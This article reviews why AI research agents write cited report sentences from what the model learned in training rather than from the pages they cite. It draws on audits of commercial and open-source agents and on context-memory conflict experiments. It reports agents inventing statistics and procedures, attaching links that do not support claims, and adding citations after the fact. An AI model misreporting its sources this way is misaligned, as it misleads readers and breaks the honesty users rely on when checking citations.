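# Why AI research agents write from memory instead of from the pages they cite

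## What does it mean for a cited report to be written from memory?

A research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic all offer one. The user types a question and some minutes later receives several pages in which most of the facts carry a numbered link. The agent may have taken a sentence from the linked page, as readers naturally assume, or it may have written the sentence from what the model learned before it opened any page and attached a link.

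In an invented example, a report on a manufacturer contains the sentence "The company has 12,000 employees" and cites page 3, the third page on the agent's source list. The model would also have answered 12,000 if asked about the company without any documents (its closed-book answer). How to judge the sentence depends on what page 3 contains and how the number got into the draft.

### Where the number can come from

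A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting the next word. If the training text mentioned the company's workforce often enough, the weights make "12,000" a likely continuation of "the company employs". The model contains no list of facts, and training does not attach a date or a source to the number. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked their probability. It rose through many small updates, and the gains decayed unless the fact appeared again. What a model can state from training alone is called its parametric knowledge, or memory for short.

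How much a model can recall depends on its size and on how often the subject came up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to specialties with fewer than 50. An automated system then compared the references with scholarly databases. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, the quality of recall followed a simple formula:

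quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much training text covers it. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. P and S together accounted for about 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that a model has to hold more facts than it has separate directions to hold them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. Recall succeeds when a fact's signal exceeds the interference. Repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less interference. They say this explanation fits the data but that the data don't prove it. The study tested references rather than headcounts, but if the pattern carries over, a large model will probably have a usable figure for a famous multinational, while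 for an obscure private firm it may produce a number that merely looks right.

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could either continue the text correctly or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered four questions without the passage, covering two wordings and both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Some of that gap comes from the stricter scoring for recall. The study also left out facts that change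 over time, such as headcounts, so its percentages can't be applied to them.

The passage test still matters for research agents. A web page about the company that doesn't give its headcount is much like the truncated passages that Calderon and colleagues used as cues, so it might prompt a model to recall a number that isn't on the page. This is an inference from short answers, because none of the models in that study searched the web or wrote a report.

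The number can also come from the context, which is the text the model receives when it writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave its name to the practice of fetching documents for a model to use, and showed that replacing the document store could update the system's knowledge as the world changed. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a search program finds Wikipedia text relevant to a question, and the model receives that text along with the question. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes the two routes as copying an answer from the retrieved text and recalling it from memorized knowledge. A model that receives retrieved text can still answer from memory, because the weights that hold its memorized knowledge also generate the answer.

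However, text in the context can also come from the model itself. *When Not to Trust Language Models* also tested a method in which the model writes a background document instead of retrieving one, then uses it to answer. The document is in the context, but everything in it comes from the model's memory. Research agents do something similar whenever they write plans and notes for themselves.

### From plan to citation

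*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, divides their work into planning, developing search queries, exploring the web and generating the report. In its notation, the model's weights are an input to every stage, including the one that fetches pages. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) distinguishes searching and reading, which bring in outside evidence, from planning, analyzing and synthesizing, which produce the model's own text. The agent adds the result of each action to a running record and writes the final report from that record, which contains both web pages and the model's own text.

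Memory can therefore enter the agent's context before it has read anything. Zhang and colleagues define planning as turning the user's question and "prior knowledge" into a list of subgoals, and they warn that invented steps in a plan can pass errors on to later stages. Suppose the plan for the manufacturer includes the line "explain how a firm of 12,000 people is organized". When the agent writes the report, it may take the number from that line, and an observer would see it come from the context even though no page supplied it.

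Next the agent turns its subgoals into search queries or decides it doesn't need to search. Some developers encourage the second choice. The survey describes a training method, IKEA, that rewards an agent for answering easy questions from internal knowledge and penalizes unnecessary searches. This saves time and money when a user wants a quick answer in a chat window, but in a cited report it leaves a sentence that isn't based on any retrieved page.

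An agent may have read only a search snippet of a page it cites. The minimal agent in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), for example, has a search tool that returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a separate tool that fetches the page itself. If the agent doesn't fetch the page, it has seen only a line or two of text, and anything more it writes under that link has to come from somewhere else.

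Between reading and writing there is usually a layer of notes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work and creates subagents, each of which searches separately and sends back condensed findings. The lead agent then composes the report from those findings. Anthropic likens the possible loss of information in these handoffs to a "game of telephone", and suggests that subagents save some kinds of output to files instead of passing everything through the lead agent. If a subagent reads a headcount of 9,000 and leaves it out of its summary, the lead agent faces a hole that page 3 did not have. (The same system keeps its plan in a store named Memory, which is a place to save text and has nothing to do with the weights.)

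Remembered claims enter a report most directly during drafting. A paragraph on the size of the firm needs a headcount, and an agent that hasn't found one may supply it from memory. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* assesses reports on their grounding in the collected pages, their consistency with those pages and how completely they answer the question. Because completeness is defined without reference to the pages, a remembered headcount of 12,000 can make a report look more complete while making it less grounded. Not all agents draft in one pass after they finish reading. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) alternates between drafting from evidence and a reasoning step that deepens the draft, so the model has several chances to add text of its own.

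Citations may be added last. In Anthropic's system, a separate CitationAgent receives the finished report along with the documents and looks for the places where citations belong. If the 12,000 is already in the draft, the agent can attach page 3 to it, and the sentence then looks like any other sourced sentence.

### Conflict, gap and agreement

Suppose first that page 3 puts the headcount at 9,000. This is a context-memory conflict, meaning that a page in the context contradicts what the model would state from memory. The report's 12,000 then fails on citation correctness, which requires the cited page to support the claim, and anyone who opens the page can see the failure in seconds. Memory is the most obvious explanation, since 12,000 is also the closed-book answer, but the agent might also have found 12,000 on page 7 and cited the wrong page.

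Now suppose page 3 covers the company's history and products but gives no headcount. None of the other retrieved pages has one either, so this is an evidence gap. The agent could search again, leave the number out or tell the reader that it found none. If it writes 12,000 from memory and cites page 3, the result is a memory intrusion, which is a claim from memory where the task called for what the pages contain. (The 12,000 in the conflict version is also a memory intrusion if it came from memory.) This error is harder to check than a conflict, because a reader can easily spot a contradictory figure but has to read the whole page to confirm that a figure is missing.

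In the last version, page 3 also contains the figure 12,000. The agent may have copied the figure from the page, or it may have written it from memory and then found a page that matched. The sentence and the link would be identical either way, so a reader can't tell from them which happened. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a page naming Berlin. The model may have used the page or answered from memory. They call a citation faithful only if the page both supports the statement and influenced the writing of it.

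When the page supports the sentence, it hardly matters to the reader of that sentence whether the agent wrote it from the page or from memory, but it does matter for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that ignored page 3 would have written 12,000 whatever the page contained, so many correct citations in cases where memory and page agree are weak evidence of what it will do when there is a conflict or a gap.

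### Supported and true

Whether the cited page supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. The table below shows the possible combinations for the sentence "The company has 12,000 employees". It adapts a scheme from *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), a study of models that label short texts.

| | True of the world | Not true of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the page** | Page 3 has 12,000, and the company employs 12,000 | Page 3 has 12,000, but the company employs 9,000 |
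| **Not supported by the page** | Page 3 has 9,000 or no headcount, but the company does employ 12,000 | Page 3 has 9,000 or no headcount, and the company employs 9,000 |

This table doesn't sort numbers by where they came from. A remembered number can fall in any of the four cells, and an unsupported number may not have come from memory, since agents also misread pages and make arithmetic mistakes.

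Ordinary fact checking misses the case in the lower left cell. A fact checker looks up the company's latest annual report, finds 12,000 and passes the claim without checking page 3. Automatic grading against an answer key has the same problem. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company trained its research agent partly on tasks with known answers, and that a second model used those answers to grade the responses. If a grader checks only whether the answer matches the key, it gives the same mark whether the agent read the number or remembered it. To catch the unsupported claim, someone has to open the cited page and look for the number.

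A true claim still does some harm when the cited page doesn't support it. Readers can't confirm the claim from the link, and they may think the page contains evidence that it doesn't. If two reports cite different pages for the same remembered figure, they will look like independent confirmation even though neither page contains it. A remembered figure can also be out of date, because it was true as of some unknown date in the training text. A company's headcount, for example, may be correct this year but wrong after the next round of layoffs.

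An agent's memory, built up from many documents, can be right where the page it cites is wrong. Page 3 may be years old, or count only the staff in one country. It may also be a poor source. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms tuned for search engines over more authoritative sources that ranked lower. If page 3 has 9,000 and the company really employs 12,000, an agent that writes 12,000 is right about the company but misreports its source, while one that writes 9,000 reports its source accurately but misinforms the reader. The first agent would pass a fact check, but the second would score higher on context faithfulness, the degree to which an output follows the context rather than memory.

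Even the column headed "true" relies on a record that can go out of date. OpenAI's test of its agent for invented facts about people overstated the error rate because some accurate answers didn't match an outdated answer key. For example, the agent could correctly list more children of a well-known person than the key did. Similarly, an agent whose memory disagrees with page 3 can't tell from the two figures alone which is out of date. It can look for the company's annual report and cite that, or it can give the page's 9,000 and tell the reader why the number is in doubt. Either way, the remembered figure can prompt a check without being attributed to page 3.

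## How often do research agents' claims lack support, and how much of that is memory?

Several research groups have audited research agents by opening the cited pages and looking for the claims. Between a fifth and three quarters of citations fail this check, depending on the agent and the method. None of these audits shows how many of the failed claims came from memory, because none of them also asked the model the same questions without documents. Some do identify the step at which a claim lost its support, and for many failures that makes memory an unlikely explanation.

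### Checking links against pages

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, reported citation accuracy of 40–80% across commercial research agents. They ran 303 questions through the products' public websites and date their results to August 27, 2025. Of the questions, 168 came from a website about contested public issues and 135 from specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine. GPT-5 then judged, for every statement in an answer and every source on the product's list, whether the source supported the statement. Two of the resulting rates matter here:

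citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

| Product (August 2025) | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
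| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) | 53.6% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% |

If the 12,000 in the invented report is on page 7 and the agent cites page 3, the citation counts as inaccurate but the statement counts as supported. Because the right-hand column doesn't count wrong links, it is the better guide to how often agents write from memory. Some of its figures are hard to believe, though. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and 6 citations. At 58% accuracy, three or four citations per answer should have pointed to a supporting source, yet only 2.5% of the relevant statements had a supporting source. For both figures to be right, most of the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant.

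The judge's decisions on support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 over 100 checks). About 15% of the source URLs returned no readable page, and Venkit and colleagues left those sources out. A claim an agent took from a paywalled article could therefore count as unsupported.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 newer models in the same research setup. The 130 queries came from DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks, and BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Nearly all the links worked and most led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported far fewer of the claims: 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.2, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 24% for an open model, OSS-120B. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't contain it or left the judge uncertain, so the score doesn't separate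 contradicted claims from missing ones. The method also assigns a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it, so a sentence can fail because of a page the agent never meant to cite for it.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and page visits an agent could make. As they raised the limit from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect information overload, in which the model mixes up facts from many pages. If agents wrote unsupported claims mainly because they filled gaps in their evidence from memory, more searching should have helped, so the result is weak evidence against that explanation in this setup. It isn't conclusive, because an agent that searches longer may also attempt more claims.

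### Why the rate is only an upper bound

A claim can lack support for reasons other than memory. The agent may have misread a line on page 3 that mentions 12,000 customers. It may have merged two sources and given the manufacturer its parent company's headcount, or found the right number on page 7 and attached the wrong link. These errors fail the same check as a remembered figure, so the rate of unsupported claims is an upper bound on the share of claims that were both remembered and unsupported. The bound doesn't cover remembered claims that happen to match the cited page, because they pass the check.

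Some audits also classify the failures. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use a taxonomy called PING, which covers errors in planning, in the use of evidence and in the claims themselves. They first compare a claim in the agent's report with the documents it cites. If those don't support it, they check everything else the agent retrieved. They classify the claim as a misattribution if they find support there and as a fabrication if they don't.

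Across six agents, 10–15% of claims were fabrications and 7–21% were misattributions. About two thirds of the failures by OpenAI's agent were fabrications, while about two thirds of those by Salesforce's open-source agent were misattributions. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose most of their 100 queries because two other agents had struggled with them. The researchers also name products rather than model versions, and they had to use what the websites displayed to reconstruct what the commercial agents had read. They say their method locates errors in the workflow but doesn't diagnose causes inside the model.

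A fabrication in this sense may still be a misreading, a recalled fact or a pure invention. One apparent invention comes from FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks built by a team at the electronics company Oppo. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, one system claimed that an investment fund had an annual return of exactly 30.2% over 20 years, although such data isn't public. If nobody published the figure, it probably wasn't in the training text either, so the model would have made up a plausible number rather than recalled one.

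The Oppo team sorted the errors in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The reports came from systems including Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, both from 2025. Invented content made up nearly 20% of the errors, not of all claims. It often appeared after a system's plan had failed. For example, a system that couldn't get into a database filled the blank sections with invented content.

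The October 2026 error analysis, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, uses the category "synthesis hallucination" for reports in which the agent lacked evidence and filled the gap, commonly from parametric knowledge. GPT-5, acting as judge, found this error in 25 of 100 reports by Open Deep Research (running GPT-5) and in 80 of 100 by Step Deep Research (running Step-3.5-Flash). The agents often wrote things they hadn't found, but the attribution to memory is an assumption built into the category, because the judge had only the record of each run and no closed-book answers to compare it with. We also can't tell what share of the sentences was affected, since the analysis counts whole reports.

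### Tracing a sentence back to its origin

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues give the most detailed account of where support disappears. They recorded what each component of three open-source systems received and wrote during 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks. In one of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline and several researchers write notes from search results. An orchestrator then writes the final report from the outline, the notes and a source registry, which lists the titles and addresses of the pages that the system has verified. Everything in the report should therefore come from one of those three.

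The tracing program takes one report sentence at a time and uses GPT-5 mini as its judge:

1. The judge looks for passages in the plan, notes and registry that support the sentence, and has to copy them word for word. If it finds none, or they cover only part of the sentence, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The program sets aside passages that have no citation of their own. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is "uncited input reliance".
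3. The program compares the sentence's links with those on the supporting passages. A sentence without links is an "uncited output", and one that lacks some of the necessary links has "insufficient citations".
4. If the sentence passes, the program moves to the component that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test there. It stops when it finds an error or reaches a retrieved page.

Suppose a researcher's note links the 12,000 to page 7, but the report cites page 3. The trace ends in "insufficient citations", although the number has a documented origin. If the 12,000 appears only in an uncited line of the plan, the result is uncited input reliance. If it appears in none of the three places, the orchestrator supplied it.

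Hirsch and colleagues' results for AI-Q imply that about 10% of the report sentences that needed a citation had no origin in the plan, notes or registry, though they don't report this figure directly. They sampled 193 sentences that needed a citation. The orchestrator, running GPT-5.2, had made a mistake in 30.9% of them, and 31% of those mistakes were hallucinations, which comes to roughly 18 sentences. This is the closest any of the audits comes to a ceiling on unsupported claims from memory at the writing stage, but it's a rough ceiling. It includes sentences that were mostly in the notes and had one detail added, and the program's labels matched those of human annotators only 76% of the time in a test on 50 sentences.

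One of these hallucinations does seem to come from memory. The report cited a study of what Japanese consumers would pay for safer food, and drew conclusions from it that were not in the orchestrator's inputs. The cited page does discuss some of those points, which Hirsch and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned about the subject in training. The model could also have inferred the points from the title. If they did come from memory, the link was a post-rationalization, a citation that seems to fit a claim the model had already produced. A check against the web page alone might have found part of the report's sentence supported.

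Memory can also enter through the researchers' notes, which the 10% doesn't cover. AI-Q's researchers run a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B. Of 200 sampled sentences from their notes, 70.8% contained a mistake, and 79% of those mistakes were hallucinations, so more than half of the sampled sentences contained something that the search results didn't support. In one case, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands, and cited a real documentation page that doesn't contain it. The orchestrator turned this into a vaguer sentence and kept the link. That sentence matched the note, so only the fourth step of the trace revealed that the procedure was invented.

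Overall, the trace attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researchers. The method somewhat favours that result because it works backward and stops at the first mistake. When both components have mishandled a claim, the error counts as the orchestrator's.

In these three systems, too, the overall failure rate is a poor guide to how much was written from memory. Citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation whose links support them, was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations accounted for only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's final reports, but 95% in TrajectoryKit's. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open, even where the notes may have supported the claim. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached a made-up precise statistic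 to a source that didn't contain it.

TrajectoryKit runs a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, while MS-Agent uses models from the GPT-5 family. Hirsch and colleagues think model capability explains the difference, but they didn't swap models within a system to test this.

A small change to AI-Q's instructions supports the view that many of its failures were dropped citations. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". Uncited outputs, which are sentences that had cited support in the notes but lost the citation in the orchestrator's text, then fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. Citation recall on 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, a modest gain given standard errors of three to four points.

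### Hard-to-find facts and familiar ones

Memory looks like a much smaller problem in search tasks. In an August 2026 study of long-horizon search agents, which work through many steps to find a single answer, the agents answered hard questions without retrieving the key document only 2.2% of the time.

The October 2026 error analysis supports the same conclusion for BrowseComp. MiroThinker-30B answered 17 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge found no search errors in 17 runs. GPT-5-mini answered 15 correctly and had 14 error-free searches. On XBench-DS, another set of search questions, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 correctly but had only 19 error-free searches, so at least 22 correct answers followed a flawed search. In most of the flawed runs, the agent stopped too early. Some of those 22 answers may have come from memory, though lucky guesses or an overly strict judge would produce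 the same gap.

We would expect a low rate on hard questions if recall depends on how often a subject appears in the training text, as Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references. People who write such questions look for facts that few pages contain. A model will rarely have memorized these facts, and if it guesses, it will usually be wrong and lose the point. An agent therefore usually has to find the document to answer correctly.

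Much of a research report consists of easier material, such as what a company makes, how a technique works or when a law took effect. Many pages in the training text repeat facts like these, so the model can state them without searching and will often be right. The agent may never have looked for them. In the audit by Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 Deep Research averaged about 142 statements from 18 sources per answer, and it probably didn't run a separate search for each statement. In a search task, by contrast, the agent sets out to find the one fact that counts.

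One of the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced may have come from memory. A report on investment software said that certain models can show which inputs they "attended" to, and cited a journal article. The claim actually came from a researcher's note that had no citation. It is textbook material in machine learning, so a language model could easily have written it from memory, although the trace doesn't show that it did. The 2.2% can't be applied to sentences like this, because it comes from questions chosen to be hard to answer without the right page.

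## When one page contradicts the model's memory, which wins?

Short-answer experiments record the model's closed-book answer, which the audits of research agents lacked. Researchers first ask the model a question without any sources, then ask it again with a page that gives a different answer. When the model has only that page, it usually gives the page's answer. How reliably it does so depends on how the page is written, how well the model has learned the fact, whether it has already stated an answer and the instructions in the prompt.

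Two of the best-known experiments appear to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes a 2021 experiment as showing that models keep their remembered answer about 47% of the time, and a 2023 experiment as showing that they follow the page about 96% of the time. Neither number is quite what the original researchers reported, but their conclusions did differ, and much of the difference comes from how they made the contradicting pages.

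### Swapped names and rewritten passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers. They replaced the answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and measured how often it went back to the old answer:

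memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

The models were versions of T5, an early language model, with extra training on question answering. A model trained on a general question set called Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75%. Longpre and colleagues give no overall figure of 47% in their text. The closest number there comes from a sample of 40 responses that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute, of which 47.5% were made up.

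Much of the memory in this experiment came from the extra training. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, compared with 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the passages too easy to reject. If we replace "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the American capital, the sentence still mentions the USA and the Washington Monument, and both point to the old answer. They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages from scratch:

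1. They asked a model a question without documents and had it write out the background to its answer.
2. They picked a contrary answer, and ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting it.
3. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer.
4. They showed the model its own background text and dropped the question if its answer changed, since that suggested it had no firm memory of the fact.

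The model then received the contrary passage and chose between the remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain". Xie and colleagues tested the same eight models on passages with a swapped name and on newly written passages. The models often kept the remembered answer when the name was swapped, but they mostly followed the newly written passages. Because the models were the same, this comparison is better evidence that the passages matter than any comparison between the 2021 and 2023 papers.

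The 96% seems to come from a version with two contrary passages, in which ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7%. Across the eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on simple factual questions. It reached 44.9% on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

The new passages had persuasive features besides coherence. One claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, repeats the name, and cites the French government's website as proof. The repetition alone may have helped persuade the models. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that pasting in the same contrary passage several times could move models toward it as much as a carefully written explanation did.

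### When the page is right

In both experiments, many of the contradicting pages were false. People give models documents mainly for the opposite case, where the memory is wrong or out of date and the page is right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues tested this case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), using unaltered passages from six question-answering datasets. They asked each question without the passage, kept only the questions where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the passage, then asked those again with the passage. For example, a model that answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 would then receive a biography in which he caught cholera.

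The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that ignoring contradictory documents "is not a significant practical problem". That probably goes too far for research agents, because the experiment gave the model a single passage that always contained the answer. It also selected questions the model had got wrong, and wrong answers are often guesses, which a page can displace more easily than a fact the model has learned well.

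Many of the remaining errors were new wrong answers. On average, Llama2-7B switched to the correct answer in 77.0% of cases, gave a new wrong answer in 21.3% and kept its old answer in 1.6%. So if page 3 gives the manufacturer's headcount as 9,000 and the report has some other number, we can't assume that number came from the model's memory.

The model kept its remembered answer more often when that answer also appeared somewhere on the page. In one example, the model remembered Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, but the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test whether the mention itself had an effect, Kortukov and colleagues added the remembered answer below other passages, after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of remembered answers that Llama2-7B kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. A web page about the manufacturer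 could easily contain a stray 12,000, such as a count of customers or last year's headcount, which might have the same effect.

### How sure the model was

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how confident a model was before it saw the page. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer on each page by different amounts. The altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the altered names ranged from slightly wrong to absurd.

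When the model's memory was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o gave the page's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the memory was wrong and the page was right, both gave the page's answer about 90% of the time and their own about 4%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 96%, because they average over subtle and ridiculous changes to the page. For example, GPT-4o remembered the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the unaltered page listed 30. It followed the page when the page listed 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when the page listed 3, 12 or 300.

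Wu and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer without the page. Each 10-point rise in that probability lowered the chance of following the page by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. At the 4.5-point rate, a model that was 90% sure of 12,000 would be 27 points less likely to adopt the page's 9,000 than a model that was 30% sure.

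They also tried using these probabilities to choose between the two answers. A program ranked the model's confidence in each answer against its usual confidence in the same condition, with or without a page, and kept the remembered answer if it ranked higher. GPT-4o then accepted false pages about a third as often, but it rejected correct pages about four times as often (8.5% instead of 2.1%). This makes the method a poor choice for someone who wants a cited report to reflect its sources.

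### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher writing in May 2026, argues that the earlier studies disagree because they put models in three different situations, or "regimes":

1. **The model sees one page and a question.** Nothing in the prompt brings up what the model remembers, so the quality of the page matters most.
2. **The remembered answer and the page are both in play.** The model may already have stated its answer, or another source may support it. How often the model met the fact in training then matters most.
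3. **The task determines which source to use.** A prompt may ask for an answer based on the document, or for one based on the model's own knowledge.

On this account, the experiments with swapped names and those with newly written passages both belong to the first situation, and their results differ because the passages differ in quality. Jeripity Venkata didn't test that explanation, which is based on the earlier papers.

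The new experiments mainly test the other two situations. They used 450 questions from PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, with 150 each about subjects with few, a medium number of, or many Wikipedia page views. The contradicting "page" was a single confident sentence with a wrong answer picked at random from answers of the same type. For example, when the question was who directed an obscure Gus Trikonis film, the sentence named David Nutter.

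Each of the five models first answered each question without the contradicting sentence, then with it in the prompt. In a third condition, the prompt quoted the model's first answer ("You said ...") before giving the sentence. In a fourth, the first answer appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation, and the user then supplied the sentence. These four conditions took 8,970 model calls. A test of the effect of instructions took another 1,000 calls on 100 of the questions. The table shows the share of answers that followed the contradicting sentence.

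| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates how often it kept its own answer, because about a quarter of its responses in that condition gave neither answer.

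Quoting the first answer back in a single message had much less effect on some models. GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time, and Claude 94.2%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the larger drop to the conversation format, where the model's answer appears as its own earlier turn. But the user's second message in that format also began "New source disagrees", which the single-message version left out, so some of the drop may come from that warning.

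If the format does matter, it matters for research agents, because they keep a running record of their own plans and notes. An agent that opens page 3 after writing "12,000 people" in its plan for the manufacturer is in a situation closer to the conversation than to the sentence alone. The resemblance is only partial, because a passing mention in a plan isn't an answer to a direct question, and the agent isn't told that page 3 contradicts it.

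Well-known facts were harder to displace in the conversation. Claude followed the sentence 95.3% of the time for the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the time for the most-viewed ones. Jeripity Venkata fitted a curve to each model's answers, and for Claude it was

ln(odds of following the page) = constant − 0.391 × ln(page views + 1)

The odds are the chance that the model follows the page divided by the chance that it keeps its own answer. Suppose one subject gets 100 times as many page views as another. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and 0.391 × 4.6 is 1.8, so the odds are multiplied by e^−1.8, or about 0.17. If we assume that Claude follows the page 90% of the time for the less-viewed subject, the odds are 9 to 1. For the more-viewed subject they fall to about 1.5 to 1, which is 60%. (The paper doesn't state which logarithm it used, but the natural one fits the rates for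 the different groups.)

The calculation applies only to the conversation condition. When Claude saw the sentence alone, it followed the sentence at least 98.7% of the time, even for the most-viewed subjects. So if an agent reads page 3 without having already mentioned a headcount, this study gives little reason to expect it to use a remembered figure instead of the page's, even for a famous manufacturer.

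This single-author study covers short factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Some of the random wrong answers were so absurd that a model might reject them for that reason alone. For example, one sentence said that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Jeripity Venkata excluded 60 questions, including these cases, on which Llama had resisted the sentence even when it came alone. The popularity effect for Llama then shrank but persisted.

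The same paper's review of earlier work needs more caution than its experiments. The review contains the unexplained 47%, and it credits one of the findings it tries to reconcile to "Augenstein et al.", but the identifier in the reference list belongs to the paper by Xie and colleagues.

### What the instructions ask for

The last column of the table shows the largest effect in the study. All five models followed the sentence essentially every time when instructed to answer only from the document, but the three commercial models followed it 6–12% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge.

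Sun and colleagues found that instructions have a weaker hold when the contradicting page is believable. They first determined which of two competing answers a model accepted as the only correct one. Then they gave it passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly, and set five tasks on the same facts:

- copy the sentence that answers the question
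- answer only from the passage
- ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge
- combine the passage with its own knowledge
- answer from two passages, one agreeing with its memory and one contradicting it

The contradictions hardly affected copying. In the own-knowledge task, GPT-5.2 gave its remembered answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. Memory also interfered with GPT-5.2's use of the passage. When the prompt restricted it to the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

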